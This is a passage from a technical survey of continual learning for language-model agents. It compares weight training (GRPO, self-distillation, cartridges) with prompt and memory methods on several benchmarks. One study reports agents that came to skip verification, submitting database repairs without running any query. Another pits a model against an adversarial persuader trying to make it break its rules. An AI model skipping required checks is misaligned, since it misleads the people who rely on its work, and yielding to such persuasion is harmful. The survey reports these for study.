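GRPO needs a checker that can score an attempt, but no correct answer to imitate. Within a group of attempts at one task, attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, and its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / (*s* + ε)

where *m* is the mean reward of the group, *s* is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a simulated release, and an attempt earns 1 if the steps come in the right order and 0 otherwise. If two succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training pushes each attempt's probability up or down in line with its advantage, and most versions cap how far one update can go.

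If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a close relative of GRPO on a path-finding puzzle that the model almost never solved. Training on scores alone made no progress for about 250 steps. When GEPA also rewrote the prompt during training, the reward began to rise around step 50, because GEPA could use feedback about where each path had gone wrong.

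GRPO also needs several fresh attempts from the same starting point, which is possible in a simulated release system but not on a live payments database. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) rules out GRPO for agents that learn while deployed, because each real situation comes up only once. It instead uses related methods that can learn from a single attempt.

Training on scores usually disturbs a model less than imitation does, because it uses text the model wrote itself and was already fairly likely to produce. Some versions also penalise drift from the earlier model, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). The model can still lose its ability to learn new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. After training a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, Tiwari and colleagues tried to teach it HoVer-hard, a difficult version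 of the claim-checking task HoVer. Its accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there until the run ended at step 400, although the original model could learn the task. A model trained on mathematics with evolving prompts learned HoVer-hard almost as well as the original.

### Learning from itself with the answer in view

Many companies have demonstrations but no automatic checker. For this case, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, in January 2026. One model plays two roles. As the teacher it reads the task *x* and a demonstration *c*, and as the student it reads only the task. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's:

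*L*(θ) = KL( *p*(· | *x*; θ) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, *c*) )

In effect, the method takes what the model can do with a text in its context window and trains it to do the same without the text. (In practice, the experimenters got their best results with the two distributions swapped.)

The teacher is the same model with more information, so its answers are close to what the student would have written. This similarity is meant to limit forgetting. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of the requests by itself and 100% when it could read a demonstration for the same request. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for the model after supervised fine-tuning. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with supervised fine-tuning it got worse at each skill as soon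 as training on the next began.

They also compared training with reading. They asked questions based on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, none of which the model had seen. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | No false statements | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 0% | 0% | 0% |
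| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Right article placed in the context window | 91% | 100% | 100% |

SDFT did almost as well as reading the article, and it needs no search when a question arrives. But reading still did best, and it required no training. The comparison favors retrieval, because the experimenters always supplied the correct article, while a real search sometimes returns the wrong one.

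SDFT depends on how well the model learns from its context window. A model with 3 billion weights was a poor teacher and did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning. SDFT led by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. SDFT training took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Student models also picked up odd patterns, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text to refer to.

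### Compressing documents into a cache

Training a cartridge requires only documents. A language model keeps activations from the text it has read in a key-value cache, which it uses as it writes. A cartridge is a short cache of this kind that training produces directly. In the version used in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the model first writes 8,192 practice conversations about a body of text. Training then adjusts a 2,048-token cache until the model, given only the cache, answers as it would if it had read the text. The harness later loads the cache in front of each question.

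The model's own weights stay frozen, so unloading the cartridge restores the original model exactly. This protects against forgetting more strongly than a KL penalty does. But like other memories stored as activations, a cartridge isn't readable, and it has to be retrained when the documents change.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer for any method

These methods are hard to compare because researchers usually test each with its own tasks and budget. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published by Harrington, Saxena and colleagues in July 2026, is a good model of a fairer test. The learner goes through stages 1 to *K* in a fixed order, and after each stage its state changes by the rule

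θₖ = *U*ₖ(θₖ₋₁, *D*ₖ)

Here θ is everything the learner carries from one stage to the next, including a prompt or playbook, and *D*ₖ is the training data for stage *k*. The update *U*ₖ may change weights or text, or do nothing. After each stage, the experimenters test the learner on every stage, including those it hasn't reached yet. *R*(*i*, *j*) is its accuracy on stage *j* after it has learned stage *i*, and row 0 gives the untrained model's accuracy.

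An invented example with three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| After task 1 | 70 | 22 | 41 |
| After task 2 | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| After task 3 | 58 | 25 | 70 |

In this notation, backward transfer is

BWT = 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ [*R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*)], for *k* = 1 to *K* − 1

In the example, task 1 fell from 70 to 58 and task 2 from 60 to 25, so backward transfer is (−12 − 35)/2 = −23.5. Forward transfer asks whether earlier learning helped with a task before the learner had trained on it:

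FWT = 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ [*R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*)], for *k* = 2 to *K*

The score on task 2 rose from 20 at the start to 22 just before its own stage, and the score on task 3 rose from 40 to 42. Forward transfer is therefore (2 + 2)/2 = +2.

The learner in the example forgot a great deal, yet it ended above its starting score on every task. A learner that never changes has a backward transfer of zero, which looks better than the example's −23.5 even though it has learned nothing. Interpreting the summary figures therefore requires the whole matrix. In actual training, Ma and colleagues measured a backward transfer of −21.9 points for plain supervised fine-tuning on three tasks in a row, and −1.2 with replay, in two runs of each.

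### Unrelated domains and changed facts

Harrington and colleagues ran their eight methods on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. GEPA and ACE changed only text, while supervised fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO changed all the weights. The other two methods were Cartridges and In-place TTT. In-place TTT adjusts a few layers while the model reads an input, then resets them for the next one. SDFT in this study uses the model from the previous stage as its teacher, which pulls each new version back towards the last. SDPO here learns from pairs of better and worse answers, though other researchers use the same name for a form of self-distillation. Each stage of weight training had 500 examples and only about 16 updates.

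In the first setting, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE lost a little less. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed flat or got worse.

The scoring may explain part of GEPA's collapse. Each task had its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. With a prompt that GEPA had rewritten for multiple-choice biology, the model could fail the finance questions just because the prompt told it to answer with a letter. A user would still see this as forgetting, but a harness that kept both prompts and loaded the right one for each task would fix it.

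The second setting used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each of three stages, the model learned from 500 changed facts. It was tested on changed facts and on 50 stable ones, to see whether the updates damaged what it already knew. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts (0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the last, on a scale from 0 to 1), but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on the changed facts, with a peak of 6.2, and did not harm performance on the stable ones.

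The researchers then cleaned the data, because many of the "changes" were only reformatted entries or reordered lists. They also gave partial credit. On the cleaned version, the damage to stable facts from SDFT and SDPO largely disappeared, and most methods did no better on changed facts than the untrained model. At the last stage, GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The results from the first version are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

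Either way, these scores are poor for facts that anyone could look up. No method in the study could look anything up, even though the obvious baseline for facts that change every month is a searchable copy of the source, like the one Lewis and colleagues swapped in their test with world leaders.

### Company filings and chains of web actions

In the third setting, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 reports a year, one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future ones. Cartridges scored between 55% and 58% on both, and supervised fine-tuning stayed near chance. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years. GEPA's prompts filled up with general advice on financial analysis, and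 GRPO probably reinforced lucky guesses, since a correct prediction is weak evidence of good reasoning.

This is weak evidence about any method. There were only 50 test reports for each year, and only one later year remained after training on 2019. Chance alone moves a score on 50 reports by about seven points. Inferring a month's share price from a report is also an odd task that few companies will need their agents to do.

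The fourth setting is closest to what agents do at work. An agent operated a copy of Gmail through a browser, carrying out chains of steps in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a particular email. A program checked the app's state after each step, and a chain counted as a success only if every step succeeded.

Text and training both helped at every chain length. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Before supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight model completed no chains longer than one step. Afterwards, it completed 60.0% of one-step tasks, 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

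These results can't settle which route is better, because the two arms differed in almost everything else. The larger model used the playbook, which drew on 25 to 30 chains, with no separate set of test chains. The smaller model learned from successful runs by stronger models, including 1,360 for the three-step chains alone. The results do show that a text method can improve an agent on realistic work. This is in tension with Harrington and colleagues' general conclusion that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most settings.

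### Whether the text methods had a fair trial

That conclusion holds for GEPA and ACE as the study ran them. But both carried a single text from one stage to the next, and each stage could change it to suit the latest task. An agent that stored lessons as separate entries would keep its finance lessons unchanged while it learned biology, and retrieve them for later finance questions.

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) traces the forgetting to the rule for accepting a new prompt, which usually compares the old and new prompts only on the current task. The paper proposes checking each change against earlier tasks as well, and starting a separate function when a new lesson would spoil an old one. A prompt can keep its old lessons, though. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195 over two phases of command-line tasks, and it still contained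 all the lessons from the first phase. Some of those lessons were very narrow, such as the exact output a checker required, so they might not help much on other tasks.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on storing memories as separate entries. They gave large commercial models six series of related tasks, such as querying an unfamiliar database whose structure changes halfway through. They compared each agent with the same agent without memory, and measured gain as the share of the possible improvement that memory achieved. With GPT-5.4, a store that retrieves the ten most relevant memories gained 20.2%, keeping the whole history in the context window gained 20.1%, and an ACE playbook gained 8.6%. The margins of error are wide (about six points for the retrieval store), but the playbook was clearly weaker here. It also gave almost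 no benefit right when a series switched to new conditions, which suggests that the weakness Harrington and colleagues found isn't confined to small models.

The weight methods had handicaps too. Supervised fine-tuning trained only on the current stage's examples, without the replay that worked so well for Ma and colleagues. Cartridges used material from all the stages so far but still hardly improved. Harrington and colleagues say that larger models, or models in reasoning mode, might behave differently, and that their results aren't a ranking of methods.

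### Direct comparisons since then

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues ran a closer comparison in November (*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, 2026), using one model (Qwen3.5-9B) and the same tasks and feedback for both routes. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and these attempts counted towards its score before it could learn from them. The text route kept successful past attempts, whole and with their feedback, in the context window until it was full. The weight route trained an adapter with GRPO. The table gives average success over five task orders.

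| Kind of task | No learning | GRPO | Past attempts in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one code library (22 tasks) | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Managing files in AppWorld (21) | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory (22) | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Repairing queries to one database (44) | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

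Giving the agent past attempts as text raised its score by about 21 points, and training raised it by about 8. The agent mostly needed to know one particular environment, such as how an app's commands work, and a past attempt contains that knowledge in full. Training did slightly better only on the database tasks, which formed the longest series, so it may catch up when it has more to learn from. Mirtaheri and colleagues also think longer series could change how the two methods compare.

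The study's records of the agents' actions suggest why the combination did best on average. When the agent could read past attempts, it stopped looking up what it already knew, but it also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running a single query. GRPO brought back much of the checking, since only attempts that pass earn a reward. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways. In a run with past attempts alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. In a run with GRPO as well, it worked out the correct $29.75 and checked all three requests before submitting. Over 16 attempts, the agent without GRPO passed 10 times and the agent with it passed every time. This is one chosen example, and the study doesn't establish that the extra checking caused the higher scores.

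This suggests that the release agent may learn the procedure from notes from past releases but also learn to stop looking at the test run's output. An instruction to check the output, or a hook that blocks the release until the check has run, might fix this with less effort than training, but Mirtaheri and colleagues tested neither.

On some tasks, training works much better than putting examples in the context window. Fallah and colleagues had a model follow complicated rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them, adapting its attacks as the first model improved. The untrained Qwen3-8B followed its rules 27.2% of the time. It did so 24.1% of the time with examples of earlier conversations in its context window, and 75.2% after training by a form of self-distillation. Training also led to less forgetting (4.2 points against 8.9). Examples may work especially poorly on this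 task because the attacker can argue against them in the same context window. The study covered only one narrow task, with 100 scenarios, and used a basic text method.

Changing the weights also works better than changing the prompt when a model practises hard reasoning tasks for a long time. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, a GEPA prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score on HoVer-hard from 2.6% to 10.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 19.7%. On predicting the output of computer programs, the prompt raised the score from 22.8% to 30.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 41.4%. Agrawal and colleagues had found GEPA well ahead of GRPO on the ordinary version of HoVer. The two studies differ in their tasks and set-ups, and also in the amount of practice. Agrawal and colleagues allowed GRPO 24,000 attempts, whereas 300 steps of Tiwari and colleagues' training used about 77,000. Prompts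 improve quickly and then level off, so which method scores higher depends partly on how long training runs.

*WHALE* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks. Changing only the harness worked about as well as changing only the weights on questions that require a search, but much worse on mathematics and chess puzzles. Changing both beat the better single method by 8 to 10 points in each domain.

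### What is known about larger models

Almost all of these comparisons used small models, with 8 or 9 billion weights. Bigger models read better, so they could get more out of the text they are given. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that bigger models were better at teaching themselves, up to 14 billion weights. If that trend continues, size might help both routes.

The text route at least keeps working as models improve. *Learning on the Job* gave frozen models written lessons drawn from feedback on their earlier attempts. The lessons raised Mistral Large's success rate by 10.6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, which did about four times as well without lessons, gained 14.9 points from a base of 24.8%. With the lessons, Claude solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had never solved without them. But the models worked through the same 97 tasks four times, so these results mostly measure whether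 an agent can correct a mistake after someone has pointed it out. Many companies would find that useful, though it is easier than applying a lesson to a new task.

There is less evidence on changing the weights of larger models. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their HoVer-hard experiment on a model with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 2.6% to 21.0%, and adding GEPA raised it to 22.3%, but they did not run GEPA alone at that size. Asawa and colleagues tested several of the strongest commercial models of early 2026 but trained none of them. No published study seems to have tested both routes on the same series of tasks with a model of that class. A company that uses one would have to run the comparison on its own tasks, and it could start with the text route, which needs no access to the weights.

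## Checking whether an agent has learned an abstraction

An agent that does well on familiar tasks may have learned the rule behind them or may only remember the cases. To distinguish the two, a test has to make the agent apply the rule in forms and combinations it hasn't seen. The test also has to check separately that the agent has the necessary information, because a wrong answer might only mean that retrieval missed the right note or that training never stored the fact in the weights.

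### A small rule system

Suppose a company has three rules for changes to its systems. A change that is hard to undo must be tried on a test copy first. A change that touches customer data needs approval from the on-call engineer. A change that meets both conditions has to wait for office hours. There are eight kinds of change, depending on whether the change is hard to undo, whether it touches customer data, and whether it comes up during the day or at night. The agent has the text of the rules and records of past changes, which cover five of the eight kinds and are all database work.

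| Question for the agent | Right answer | What the question tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves changes to customer data? | The on-call engineer | Recall |
| What does this database change need? (The records contain one of the same kind.) | Whatever the earlier one needed | Matching a past case |
| What about a hard-to-undo change to customer data at night, which the records lack? | Wait for office hours, then use the test copy and get approval | Combining rules |
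| How should we send an email to every customer at noon? | Try it on a test list and get approval | Seeing the rule in a new form |
| A change correctly went ahead with approval but no test copy. What kind was it? | One that touched customer data and was easy to undo | Reasoning backwards |
| May I fix a spelling mistake on the payments page? | Yes | Ignoring a misleading resemblance |

An agent that copies the nearest past case can answer the first two questions but may get all the others wrong. An agent that retrieves rules from a text store may miss a relevant note about databases when it searches for "customer email". An agent fine-tuned on the records doesn't need to search, but it may have learned to answer only the questions it practised, and only in the direction it practised them.

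### The same facts, read or trained in

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same invented information in two ways. In one, they put the training documents in its context window (about an eighth of them for the largest sets). In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the documents, then asked it the questions without the documents in context.

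One set of 3,600 short examples described fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, such as a film the person had directed. The test gave the description first and asked which of four names fitted. The model answered almost every question correctly when it could read the examples. After fine-tuning, it got almost all of them wrong, although guessing would have got a quarter right. It chose names that had come at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the description.

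The training objective explains much of this. Fine-tuning makes each token more likely given the tokens before it, so when the name comes before the description, it strengthens recall of the description from the name but not the reverse. Similarly, a company's agent trained on sentences like "payments calls the ledger service" might be unable to say which services would fail if the ledger went down.

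Lampinen and colleagues also tested two-step inferences with nonsense words, such as "If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp." Fine-tuning on 69 examples worked better than guessing, probably because word association gives the right conclusion for some patterns of argument. Having the model read the examples worked much better than fine-tuning it on them.

The largest test was closer to a real body of knowledge. Its 2,200 short articles described a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and their properties, with nonsense words replacing every noun, verb and adjective. Reading still beat fine-tuning overall, but by less than in the celebrity test. Fine-tuning now did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts in a connected body of knowledge can point to the same conclusion.

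The hardest questions were about categories that the articles described only by naming the larger group they belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that group, as a person might infer that a sparrow has wings after being told only that it is a bird. Of all these tests, this one comes closest to applying a general rule to a new case, and reading the articles barely improved the model's performance on it.

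A smaller experiment tested a procedure called "derivatoids", an invented set of rules for rewriting mathematical expressions that resembles calculus but gives different results. For example, 35ˣ becomes *x*³⁵, sin becomes "meep", and a product *uv* becomes *vu* plus the product of the two rewritten parts. The model saw some combinations of functions and had to rewrite others. Reading the examples worked better than training on them when there were only a few. More examples improved training but made little difference to reading. With either method, the model did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. However, the score measured how much of the text matched the correct answer, so a model could get a good deal of credit for a wrong expression.

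### Drawing the conclusions before training

Fine-tuning did much better when the researchers had a model write out what followed from the documents and added this to the training data. They prompted the model to rephrase and reverse single sentences. In a separate prompt, they gave it all the documents and asked what followed from one of them in light of the rest. Training on the enlarged set improved performance on almost every test, and in many cases fine-tuning then did better than reading. So the original documents contained enough information, but training on them alone didn't lead the model to draw the conclusions. Shenfeld and colleagues had seen the same weakness when they trained a model on plain articles and asked it indirect questions.

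Training on the enlarged data also worked better when the researchers made each sentence a separate example. If an article states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns less from the second.

The advantage of reading depends on the model. With a smaller version of Gemini, reading did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including the two-step inferences. This is a reason to be cautious about the comparisons in the previous section, most of which used small models. Lampinen and colleagues tested only the Gemini family, and none of their tests involved a search, because the relevant documents were already in the context window.

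### Why a past episode is useful for new questions

Later in 2025, the same group offered a broader explanation in *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). They argue that training a network mostly fails to produce latent learning, which is psychologists' term for learning something that is of no use at the time. Psychologists saw it in rats in the 1920s and 1930s. Rats exploring a maze ignored food and water when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, but went straight to the right place once they needed them.

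Here *x* is an experience, *t* is a question about it, and *f*(*x*, *t*) is the answer. Training a network on (*x*, *t*, *f*(*x*, *t*)) prepares it to answer *t*, but a different question *t*′ could have been asked about the same experience. If *x* is "Plato taught Aristotle" and *t* is "Who did Plato teach?", then *t*′ might be "Who taught Aristotle?" After training, the network can answer *t* from memory, but it usually can't answer *t*′ that way. It can answer *t*′ when *x* is in its context, and retrieval puts *x* back there.

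To test this, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each assigning a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents defined a codebook, and others used one to encode a message. For certain codebooks, a few symbols appeared in the definition but never in a training message. After training, the networks could recite these definitions, and they could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in context. Without it, they failed almost completely to encode those symbols. Networks did very well if they received the right documents, mixed with irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. Retrieving only irrelevant documents hardly helped.

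The networks also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. Without training documents that contained both a definition and a message encoded with it, the networks scored only about 6% on the missing symbols, even with the right document in the context. Large language models get a lot of this practice from ordinary text, which often explains something and then uses it.

In mazes, a trained agent had to find objects it had often passed but never been asked to find. Retrieving past episodes helped here too, though the agent still did much worse than on objects it had practised finding. Turning an old route into a new sequence of moves is harder than reversing one fact.

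These experiments give a good reason to keep the original records even after training on them. A record can answer questions that nobody had thought of when the company prepared its training data. But the researchers made sure that the retrieved records included a relevant one. In practice, the search has to find old records that are relevant to a new kind of question, and the experiments did not test this.

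### New rules in realistic documents

Codebooks are a long way from the manuals and regulations that agents read at work. In February 2026, researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released a harder test called CL-bench. For it, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Each context came with knowledge the models were unlikely to have, such as the laws of an invented country, an altered technical standard or the manual for an obscure product. Preparing a context and its tasks took about 20 hours on average. (CL-bench is easy to confuse with Continual Learning Bench, in which Asawa and colleagues measure how much agents gain from one task to the next.)

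The model receives the whole context, 10,400 tokens on average, so it doesn't have to search for anything. Without the context, one model solved less than 1% of the tasks. Each task has about 17 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer must meet all of them to count as a solution. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and its grades matched those of people and two other models more than 90% of the time.

| What the context contains | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
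|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as an invented legal system | 663 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Formal rules, such as a new game or programming language | 566 | 23.7% | 17% |
| Procedures, such as a product manual | 471 | 23.8% | 19% |
| Data or a simulation whose laws the model must find | 199 | 18.1% | 12% |

When CL-bench was released, GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 23.7%. Models did worst on tasks where they had to discover a rule from data instead of applying a stated one. These tasks are the most like learning an abstraction from past cases, but they are also the benchmark's smallest category.

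A model can understand the rules and still score low. In one task, a user of an invented drone-delivery system wanted to send hazardous goods in gusting wind and insisted on a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the command wasn't in the documentation and refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the compulsory request for airspace and never specified which drone to send or where. The response met two of the four criteria.

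*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports many such near misses. In its tests, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. About three-quarters of the answers that failed only one criterion missed a local requirement, such as a prescribed label, an order of steps or a check for an unusual case. About 77% of these local requirements could not be guessed from the user's question, but nearly all of them could be traced to the context.

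This is hard for retrieval. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for searching the context, reorganising it or checking the answer, and none improved on plain reading by more than a point. A search based on the question finds text about the same subject, but it easily misses a rule thirty pages away about how every answer must end.

The paper's own method has the model list all the requirements, write an answer, check it against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%. Lists made for other tasks lowered the score below that of plain reading, so the content of the list mattered. The lists covered 94% of the relevant marking criteria, yet the model still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks. It could state nearly all the rules when asked, but had more trouble following them all in one answer.

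In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still gave 28.1% as the best reported result on CL-bench. That result came from GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Newer models won't necessarily score higher, though, since GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1% in the original tests. CL-bench also doesn't compare context learning with fine-tuning. Dou and colleagues suggest context learning as a cheaper alternative to fine-tuning with no risk of forgetting, but they didn't test whether a model trained on the same manuals would follow them better.

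### Turning a context into a skill file

If a model often overlooks rules in a long document, it could extract them once and keep them in a skill file. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, automated this in April with a method called Ctx2Skill. It needs no correct answers and no expert, because the model sets its own tests:

1. A Challenger reads the context and writes tasks with marking criteria.
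2. A Reasoner attempts the tasks with the context and its current skill file.
3. A Judge marks each criterion, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.
4. If the Reasoner fails, other copies of the model work out what knowledge was missing and add it to the skill file.
5. If the Reasoner succeeds, they revise the Challenger's own file so that its next tasks are harder.

After several rounds, the Challenger's tasks can become so extreme that the skill file fills up with advice for odd cases. The method therefore saves every version of the file, along with the hardest failure and the easiest success from each round. At the end it tests each version on both sets and computes

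score = (hard tasks solved + 1)/(hard tasks + 1) × (easy tasks solved + 1)/(easy tasks + 1)

Suppose each set has five tasks. A version that solves four hard tasks and one easy one scores 5/6 × 2/6 = 0.28. A version that solves two hard tasks and three easy ones scores 3/6 × 4/6 = 0.33 and ranks higher, although both solve five tasks in total.

When Si and colleagues tried the skill files on CL-bench, GPT-4.1 gained 5.4 points from a starting score of 11.1%. GPT-5.1 gained 4.7 points to reach 25.8%, and GPT-5.2 gained 3.2 to reach 21.4%. The self-written skills that lowered scores in Li and colleagues' tests had never been tried out, whereas with Ctx2Skill the model practises on the rules in a document it has.

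This practice uses a lot of tokens. *Ask Before You Answer* measured 2.4 to 3.1 million per task on CL-bench Life, a related set of everyday tasks. Nearly every task there has its own context, so a skill file usually serves only one task. A company that uses one manual for thousands of requests could write the file once and reuse it. Even then, the file would only supplement the manual, because the model in the tests still had the full context when it answered.

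### Learning a new rule by training on one puzzle

Changing a model's weights once had a clear advantage on ARC, a well-known test of abstraction. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues trained a model separately for each puzzle just before it answered. They made the training data from the puzzle's own pairs by treating one as the question and the others as examples, and by rotating and reflecting the grids. With this method, known as test-time training, a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of a public set of puzzles. In some comparisons, accuracy was up to six times that of a fine-tuned model without this extra training.

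The method suits ARC particularly well. The examples are complete and correct, and a rotated puzzle is usually still valid, so three examples can yield many practice puzzles. A company's release procedure can't be transformed this way, so a person or a model would have to write the variations. Lampinen and colleagues had a model do this for their invented facts.

The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model. Astra also used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Companies normally keep a released model's weights fixed while people use it, so Astra presumably works out each game in its context. If so, a strong model no longer needs separate training to learn a small set of new rules, though it still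 relies on skills its earlier training put into the weights.

### Whether a context window can hold a new field

Games and manuals contain a limited number of new ideas. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a language model to fail badly if its context is instead full of complicated, interlocking concepts that never appeared in its training data. He argues that a model uses concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights, learned from many examples of people using them correctly.

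Byrnes gives the example of a group of AI systems sealed off for the equivalent of a hundred years and told to build new sciences. Each generation of ideas would build on the one before, as quantum chemistry builds on quantum mechanics. By the end, the systems' original weights would contain almost none of the ideas they needed. He thinks they would have stalled long before then, no matter how long their context windows were or how good their notes were.

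Byrnes also argues that training can't simply teach a fixed network to learn in this way. When a system learns for years, each step changes what it can do next. He holds that the only practical way to find out what a large learning system would know after millions of steps is to run them, with real changes to the weights. A fixed network can't predict the result without doing that work, and if someone does run the steps, the learning happens in that process, not in the fixed network.

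One objection is that current models do more than imitate people, since reinforcement learning also rewards them for solving problems. Byrnes answers that his second argument doesn't depend on the kind of training, because the fixed network would still have to stand in for millions of steps of learning.

The experiments above are mixed evidence on Byrnes's first argument. In the codebook and celebrity tests, models reasoned more flexibly about information they could read than about information in their weights, which goes against the idea that information in the weights is always easier to use. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 coped fairly well with documents full of new rules, meeting three-quarters of the criteria. But scores fell as the input grew longer. Lampinen and colleagues also found that reading worked much less well when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. They suggest that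 models use a long context less effectively when its contents are unfamiliar, which is close to what Byrnes would predict. If unfamiliar names alone hurt performance this much, unfamiliar concepts might hurt it more.

Another reply is that an agent doesn't need all its notes in context at once. In *Context Language Models* (2026), agents with a context limit of 128,000 tokens spent twelve hours on each of ten tasks improving a code repository. With the ordinary harness, they stopped making progress within two hours. With three methods for managing what stays in the context, they kept making progress for the full twelve hours. Careful note-keeping can therefore extend learning well beyond the point where an agent with a simple harness stops improving. However, each task lasted only twelve hours, not a century, and the agents were improving software with ideas that programmers already use.

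Recent results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with a strong version of Byrnes's view. OpenAI says Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems, so a model can get well beyond its training data. Byrnes had already responded to an earlier mathematical system, which used a proof assistant to check its proofs. He pointed out that people developed mathematics for centuries without one and had to judge for themselves whether an idea was sound. That is a fair point about a sealed group of AI systems founding a new science, but it matters less for an agent at work, which can often run a test or ask an engineer.

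The systems could also train on their own discoveries. Byrnes accepts that this would be real continual learning, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could come up with useful new concepts and get them into their own weights. Self-distillation has worked when people supplied the demonstrations, which is an easier problem.

None of these studies varied the number of new concepts that depend on one another, which is central to Byrnes's argument. A direct test could define ten invented concepts, then ten more in terms of the first ten, and so on for many layers. One copy of a model would read the definitions, another would train on them and their consequences, and both would face problems that need the newest layer. If the copy that only read the definitions fell behind as layers were added, Byrnes would be right about the limit, and the test would show roughly where it lies.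 Most companies add new concepts slowly and explain them in terms of familiar ones, so their agents probably deal with only a few layers.

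## Building domain expertise from documents and past cases

An experienced engineer on a payments team knows the relevant facts, vocabulary and procedures, can judge an odd refund by comparing it with earlier ones, and knows which file to open to answer a question. An agent can lack any of these, and the remedy depends on which is missing.

### What each part of expertise needs

Retrieval works best for facts, because facts change and people want to see their sources. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Oded Ovadia and colleagues compared training a model further on a body of text with letting it search the text. Retrieval did better, both for facts that were probably in the model's original training data and for new ones. In 2024, Angels Balaguer and colleagues tested both methods on questions about agriculture. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by about six percentage points, and adding retrieval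 raised it by about five more.

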